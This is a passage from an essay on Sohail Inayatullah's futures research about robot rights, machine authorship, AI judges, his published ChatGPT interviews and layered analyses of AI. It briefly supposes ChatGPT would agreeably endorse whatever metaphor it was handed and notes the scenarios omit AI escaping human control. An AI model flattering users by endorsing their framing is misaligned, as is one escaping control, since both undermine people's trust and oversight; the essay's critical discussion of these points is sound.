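The European proposal shows why "robots will have rights" is an ambiguous forecast. An electronic person would mainly have had a duty to compensate the people it injured. Karnow's "electronic personalities" had a similar purpose. According to Harris, Karnow wanted a legal fiction that would allow new kinds of economic interaction and shield individual humans from certain liabilities.

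Even a real right for robots can rest on human interests. Gunkel describes a proposal by two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, to give domestic social robots a right to privacy to protect the family's personal data. Gunkel argues that a robot could have this one right without the vote or any other human right. Kate Darling, a technology and legal scholar, has argued for protecting social robots from violence through laws similar to those on animal welfare. As Gellers summarises her argument, people become attached to such robots and suffer when they see somebody abuse one. A court could enforce such a law without deciding whether the robot suffers.

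Rights for the machine's own sake need a different justification. Gunkel explains the two main theories of what a right is. Under will theory, the holder of a right must be able to claim it, while under interest theory others can claim it on the holder's behalf, which is how a child or an animal can have rights. A robot would need fewer abilities to have rights under interest theory, but it must still have interests, and there is no agreed way to establish that a machine has them.

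The nearest thing to a protection of this kind has come from an AI company, Anthropic, which in August 2025 allowed some of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations and gave the models' possible welfare as a reason. Anthropic can withdraw the feature at any time and no public authority reviews its decision, so in Stone's terms the models have no legal right.

McNally and Inayatullah did not specify what kind of right would fulfil their forecast. If a legislature made AI agents legal persons before 2038 only so that they could sign contracts, the forecast would be literally correct.

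### Authorship and automated judges

Copyright law has given courts a direct chance to recognise a machine as an author. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied to register a picture with his system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that American copyright law requires a human author. The judges noted that the statute is written for authors who can own property, have a lifespan and may leave heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. A win would have given the machine very little, because Thaler was claiming the copyright for himself as the machine's owner. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, passed in the year the robot paper appeared, treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

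The paper's three-stage forecast about computers in the courts has proved more accurate. Computers now routinely find precedents, the first stage, and have begun to help with legal reasoning, the second. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs and included the answers in his ruling. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew error-filled orders that their staff had drafted with AI.

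The third stage, in which the computer decides the case, has met resistance. Press reports in 2019 claimed that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, but its justice ministry later denied this. The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes as high-risk AI systems that help judges research and apply the law, and according to its recitals a human must make the final decision. Private arbitration has moved faster. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes, with a human arbitrator reviewing each award. McNally and Inayatullah gave no date for automated judgment, so their forecast of it cannot yet be proved wrong.

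Two of the paper's other forecasts had dates, and both failed. The first was that biochip computers, which would use biological molecules in place of silicon, would arrive in the early 1990s. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA in a test tube to solve a small routing problem, but only as a laboratory demonstration, and manufacturers continued to build computers from silicon. The second was that a science court, in which experts would settle disputed technical facts, would exist within ten years. American reformers had been proposing one since the 1960s, but there was still no such court by 1998. The Supreme Court had instead ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) that trial judges must decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to hear. Two misses are a small sample, but they are a reason to put little weight on the dates in the main forecast.

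## Causal layered analysis of AI and the case against technological determinism

### ChatGPT analyses itself

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, Shiqin Choo, a LinkedIn contact of Inayatullah's, asked it what causal layered analysis was and posted the answer, which was wrong about the method's founders, structure and purpose. Inayatullah waited a week, questioned the chatbot himself, and published the conversation in two parts as *Interview by Sohail Inayatullah with ChatGPT* (2023).

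This time ChatGPT named the right inventor but the wrong layers: literal, mythic, systemic and visionary. When Inayatullah asked it to apply the method to itself, it used those four. He then gave it the correct layers, and it produced a new analysis. For the litany, it described itself as a machine-learning model trained on a large body of text. For the system, it described itself as a product of the technology industry that depends on data, computing power and regulation. For the worldview, it described people's beliefs about what AI does to society, work and privacy. For myth or metaphor, it reused its earlier "mythic" answer, that people see it as a tool for automating tasks and may overestimate how much it understands.

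Inayatullah pointed out that this is not a metaphor. ChatGPT had offered two metaphors at the start, a computer's "brain" and a "librarian". Inayatullah suggested H.G. Wells's "global brain", decided it was too individualistic, and proposed "Gaian Brains" and then "Gaian Mind", which refer to the idea that all life on Earth is interconnected. ChatGPT called both Gaian names interesting and gave reasons for them.

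Inayatullah was amazed that ChatGPT could do a reasonable causal layered analysis of itself and, with prompting, begin to understand metaphors. The transcript is less impressive than his reaction suggests. ChatGPT could sort facts about itself under headings once it had the right ones, but Inayatullah supplied the metaphor at the deepest level. If he had preferred "plagiarist", ChatGPT would probably have supported that too. He noticed that it never questioned him, and expected that bots capable of real dialogue would come next.

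In the second part, Inayatullah asked ChatGPT for four scenarios of its own future, using a scale he had developed with Milojević that runs from no change through marginal and adaptive change to radical change. The scenarios differed mainly in how capable the model was. Marginal change meant a larger dataset, adaptive change added regulation and easier conversation, and radical change meant artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. None of the four described anyone owning the system, making money from it or losing a job to it. Inayatullah admitted that he had not asked about ownership or outsourcing, which belong to the second level of his own method, though he cited a report that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour.

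He also asked whether ChatGPT could imagine having legal rights. It replied that the law typically grants rights to living beings who can experience harm or benefit. When he asked what would happen if a lawyer argued the case, it said that lawmakers and courts would have to decide. Inayatullah reported the second answer but did not challenge the first, although he had relied in 1988 on Stone's account, in which companies and ships have legal rights without being alive.

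Inayatullah concluded that ChatGPT could do the "grunt" research and leave futurists free to work with communities. In another conversation, published as *Investigating the Futures Triangle with ChatGPT* (Inayatullah and Mercer, 2023), he asked about another of his methods, the futures triangle, which maps the pull of the future, the push of the present and the weight of the past. ChatGPT replied that it was not aware of the method. A futurist who gave ChatGPT the research in 2023 would have had to check the results carefully.

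### From "surveillance monster" to "partner in evolution"

Three years later Milojević and Inayatullah published their own layered analysis of AI in *Love, Power, and Spirit*. Milojević, who grew up in Yugoslavia and calls herself a techno-sceptic, writes that ChatGPT won her over because it saved her the time and copy-editing fees that her non-standard English had required. The rest of the article is much less positive about the digital world. It ends with a table that compares current reality with a transformed one at each level of CLA.

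At the litany level, people now use AI mainly for speed and efficiency, and the headlines are about data extraction, digital exclusion and insecure work. In the transformed version, the headlines are about AI tutors, platforms for personal growth and a global democratic process. The current system is late capitalism, with Western and male-dominated structures, wealth that accumulates at the centre, and regulators who react after the event. Milojević and Inayatullah would replace it with a digital commons, a community economy and global rules for equity.

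The worldview behind the current system is a belief in linear progress, which treats AI as a neutral tool and harm to nature or minorities as necessary for progress. The alternative is an ecological worldview that also respects spiritual and intuitive knowledge. At the deepest level, the metaphors change from a "surveillance monster" and a "bureaucratic assistant" to a "relational mirror" and a "partner in evolution", and from the Wild West to a mycelium network, the fungal threads thought to link trees underground.

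The change of metaphor at the bottom layer is supposed to drive the changes in the others. Milojević and Inayatullah regard metaphors as frames for action that influence how people develop, use and govern technology. People who see AI as a monster will try to contain it, while people who see it as an assistant will ask how fast it works. Those who see it as a mirror might ask what they can learn from it about the people who built it, and that question could lead to different designs and rules.

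Milojević and Inayatullah describe a senior futurist who felt guilty about using AI, as though he were cheating, and then came to think of it as grace. The new metaphor changed how he felt about a tool. Creating a digital commons is a much bigger step, and they do not explain who would pay for it or why the owners of existing systems would give up control. The Southern Cross faculty left a similar gap when they stopped at the image of a garden. A company could also adopt the new metaphor and change nothing else. If it collects intimate data, it would much rather its customers thought of the product as a partner than as a surveillance monster, even though they might be safer thinking of it as a monster.

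### Exclusion by drop-down menu

Milojević and Inayatullah's clearest example of a worldview built into technology is the drop-down menu. When an online form's country-of-birth menu lists only states that exist today, a person born in Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia has to pick a different country or give up. Other forms offer only two genders, or a list of occupations that omits caregiving and informal teaching. They call this loss of alternatives "optioncide" and point out that the coder could simply add "other, please specify". Because the fix is so easy, the example shows that a supposed technical necessity can be a choice, or an oversight nobody bothered to correct.

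Milojević and Inayatullah also connect such exclusions with deaths. Hamid Khazaei, a 24-year-old Iranian asylum seeker in Australia's offshore detention system, died of septicaemia after delays in treating a leg infection. Wishma Sandamali, a Sri Lankan woman who had overstayed a student visa, died in detention in Japan. They call the link between digital omission and this kind of harm "measurable", but they do not measure it or identify a form or algorithm that contributed to either death. By their own account, the causes were officials' delay, neglect and rigid rules, and software played little part.

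The menu is also an odd model for generative AI, which accepts whatever a person types. Milojević's own experience was nearly the opposite of choosing from a closed list. She noticed bias in the output, which sometimes made her sound like "a British bureaucrat".

### Scenarios for AI

The article's four scenarios use the scale that Inayatullah had given ChatGPT. In the no-change scenario, the "Wild West Web" or "Techbrotopia", public education is dismantled, jobs turn into gig work and wealth flows to the centre. In the marginal scenario, "Don't Rock the Virtual Boat", governments regulate as little as possible for fear of missing the AI revolution, and some introduce a basic income. In the adaptive scenario, AI tutors allow teachers to become coaches, and cooperative platforms spread wealth. The radical scenario is the joint evolution of humans, AI and spirit. Milojević and Inayatullah measure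 change by who benefits and by how aware people become, whereas in ChatGPT's answer it depended on the power of the model.

Inayatullah had offered four different scenarios in 1998. "Business as Usual", in which people treat technology as neutral and it renews capitalism, resembles the first two scenarios of 2026. The "Communicative-Inclusive Society", in which humans, plants, angels and technology all take part in the conversation, is an early version of the radical scenario. The other two have no counterpart in the 2026 set. In the "Artificial Society", people would at first demand rights to procreate and to disconnect from the net, but eventually the boundary between human and machine would disappear, and so would the idea of rights. In "Societal Collapse", the planet strikes back and rights go to the physically strongest.

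The newer set of scenarios is narrower as a result. The worst future Milojević and Inayatullah describe is a continuation of the present. They call for global rules on AI weapons, but none of their scenarios includes a catastrophe caused by AI or a system that escapes human control. These are serious omissions in work meant to widen the range of futures people consider.

Their radical scenario has a small prototype. Participants in a workshop in Thailand imagined a holographic AI Buddha that would offer mindfulness and moral guidance. A year later, Inayatullah and a coder, Karla Congson, created "digital twins" of the Buddha and of Sarkar, which give personal and policy advice based on their texts. Milojević and Inayatullah report no test of the advice. As with the drop-down menu, somebody had to choose what to include, in this case the texts. The Buddha wrote nothing, and Buddhist schools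 disagree about which scriptures are authoritative.

### The case against determinism

Milojević and Inayatullah reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. They write that the future of AI is "not predetermined" and that AI amplifies whatever values people bring to it.

Inayatullah had been working towards this position for decades. His 1990 article *Deconstructing and Reconstructing the Future* distinguished predictive, cultural and critical approaches to futures research. *Ontological distancing in a liminal world* summarises a later version of this scheme, in which predictive researchers use evidence to guide decisions and assume an external world that language describes neutrally. Cultural researchers ask what the future means to different peoples. Critical researchers ask how one picture of the future came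 to seem natural and who gains from it. From the critical standpoint, a forecast can close off alternatives, because people who believe only one future is coming stop putting money and effort into any other.

He and Milojević applied the argument to the internet in a 1999 chapter, which they reworked in 2015. They argued that the internet, which optimists expected to be democratic and inclusive, was deepening inequalities of gender, class, language and geography, and that the future it promised was mostly Western, male, technocratic and corporate. In their view, groups that were behind could catch up only on the terms, and in the language, of those already ahead. In 2026 they thought the basic disparities remained, though Milojević's experience suggests that AI has lowered the language barrier for some people.

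This is a good argument against the idea that technology is neutral, but a weaker one against determinism. A determinist can agree that coders decide what goes into a menu and still think that competition decides which systems spread. The marginal scenario includes this competitive pressure, since governments hold back from regulation for fear of losing a race. If AI amplifies what already exists, and wealth is already concentrated, then the Wild West Web is the most likely of the four futures unless something interrupts it. Milojević and Inayatullah hope for greater awareness, but they do not show how it would overcome the competition.

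Inayatullah's own forecasts were often less open than his theory. In 1988 McNally and Inayatullah called robot rights "an eventuality" and wrote that trying to deter the use of technology would be "foolish and impossible". Ten years later Inayatullah wrote that robots would have legal rights one day, "to be sure!", but in the same essay he also wrote, "What the future will be like we cannot say."

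The remark about deterring technology is fairly easy to reconcile with his later views. In the same passage, the two planners wrote that the results could be positive with "proper forecasting and control", so they thought people could still choose how technology was introduced. They also proposed developing alternative scenarios by tracing how robots might move over time along three axes: from flesh to machine, from rightlessness to full human rights, and from stationary to moving. They never wrote the scenarios. Their position was a mild determinism, in which the machines will come anyway and society decides what to do with them.

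Inayatullah's certainty about rights is harder to defend. He holds that rights are conventions which people win through political struggle, but a struggle can be lost, and a legislature can refuse robots rights however sophisticated they become. His confidence seems to have come from history, which he read in 1998 as a linear movement towards more rights, with cycles and setbacks. That replaces technological determinism with something close to historical determinism. He presented "to be sure" as what he and McNally believed, so it is hard to excuse as a provocation.

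By 2026 Inayatullah was more careful. He asks what will happen "when AI or if AI gains rights", and adds that these rights might be nominal, like those of animals. He does not withdraw the earlier forecast. The article also draws on Sarkar's idea of a next phase of evolution in which mind enters technology, which again gives history a direction.

### Objections to the method

The results of CLA depend heavily on the analyst, and "Gaian Mind" is a small example of this problem. In *To Augment Human Capacity*, Farrow (2019) applied CLA to 5,000 years of AI's history and prehistory, together with genealogy, a form of history that looks for breaks in how people think. Farrow traced AI to a human drive to expand mental and physical capacity, seek advantage and survive. Milojević and Inayatullah start from capitalism, patriarchy and colonialism. Both accounts may be illuminating, but CLA has no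 procedure for choosing between them where they conflict.

A defender could reply that CLA is meant to open up a discussion, so different results are welcome. CLA should then be judged by whether groups that use it later make better decisions than groups that don't, which workshop reports are not usually designed to measure. *Artificial intelligence water futures and a living constitution* (2024) describes a two-day workshop that spent most of its time on scenarios and CLA. Its stated purpose was to show participants that the organisers had heard and valued their work, which does not establish whether the work was good.

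The most detailed criticism came in 2008 from Riedy, a Sydney researcher who later credited Inayatullah's papers, along with Richard Slaughter's work, with showing him how uncritical his own futures research had been. Riedy's paper *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis* compared CLA with Integral Theory, a framework by the American writer Ken Wilber. Wilber distinguishes the inner from the outer side of things, and the individual from the collective, which gives four quadrants: psychology, behaviour, culture and social systems.

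On this grid, the litany and the system both describe the outside of things, while worldview and myth both belong to culture. Moving from system to worldview therefore changes the subject of the analysis but does not necessarily deepen it. Riedy pointed out that an analysis of culture can be superficial too. CLA also gave little attention to the individual mind. If a powerful politician blocks climate policy for reasons of personal history, a study of the party's worldview may miss those reasons. The same could happen with AI, where a few company heads make major decisions.

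Riedy also complained that CLA gave no explicit basis for preferring one worldview to another, and that some participants might not have developed the capacity to step outside their own. Riedy's "Integral CLA" would cover all four quadrants and assess scenarios by their degree of development and inclusion.

The journal *Futures* published a debate on the subject in 2010, which Inayatullah (2010) introduced in *Epistemological pluralism in futures studies*. His own reply was fierce. Inayatullah (2010), in *Theory and practice in transformation*, accused Riedy and Slaughter of placing Integral Theory above CLA and defining CLA in their own terms. He charged Riedy with five errors:

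1. Riedy confused Vedanta with Tantra, two Indian traditions.
2. Riedy thought that poststructuralists deny the self, when Foucault places it within structures and a history.
3. Riedy overlooked "inner CLA", which turns the method on a person's inner life.
4. Riedy treated CLA as a cultural method, although it moves through data, systems, worldviews and myths.
5. Riedy's criticism was not grounded in the practice of using CLA with varied groups.

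Inner CLA does answer the complaint about individuals. The fourth charge is weaker, because Riedy had cited Inayatullah's own statements that CLA values depth more highly and that it is a cultural method within the Integral framework. Inayatullah's objection to hierarchy is also awkward, since his own method ranks its layers.

Inayatullah had better reason to object to ranking people. Riedy's theory suggests that the Southern Cross managers, who struggled to think about money except as administrators, may not have reached the necessary stage of development. Inayatullah's explanation, that their jobs depended on thinking this way, is simpler and does not require a facilitator to rank participants by their mental development. He concluded that there was "no need for this battle", since people can use different methods for different purposes. That is sensible advice, but it does not answer Riedy's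 question about how to tell a better worldview from a worse one.

### Slaughter's view of AI

Slaughter, whose levels of futures work helped inspire CLA, has since become much more hostile to AI than Inayatullah is. In *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, Slaughter (2024) called the term "AI" a category error, arguing that intelligence is a human capability with many dimensions and no machine equivalent. He preferred "machine learning" and wrote that machines will never be conscious. He quoted the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who argues that machines have no sense of history, injury or nostalgia, and therefore no emotion, which confines them to formal logic.

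Inayatullah and Slaughter agree that technology is political and that its course is not inevitable, but Slaughter is more specific about who holds the power. He describes how Google turned a search engine into a means of making money from personal data without users' knowledge, and he sees the same strategy in AI companies' use of other people's writing and images. Inayatullah did not ask ChatGPT about these issues. Slaughter also proposes more concrete remedies, including democratic oversight of technology and internationally networked organisations to assess it.

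Slaughter differs most from McNally and Inayatullah over whether a machine could be anyone's partner. McNally and Inayatullah had cited the users who became attached to Weizenbaum's ELIZA as a sign that people would come to accept machines as alive. Slaughter instead cites Weizenbaum to argue that people project meaning onto a program's words, much as they see animals in clouds, and on this view calling a machine a "partner in evolution" is another such projection.

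Slaughter underestimated the systems, which now do work that he would have reserved for human intelligence. A very capable machine might still have no consciousness, but he mostly asserts that it could not be conscious rather than arguing for it, and Morozov assumes that nothing in a machine's past could matter to it. Inayatullah has no better evidence for his belief that mind can enter technology. Slaughter also does not reject every use of AI. He welcomed a chatbot intended to "de-politicise" GPT and an AI-augmented programme for Integral thinking, both of which sound fairly similar to a digital Sarkar.
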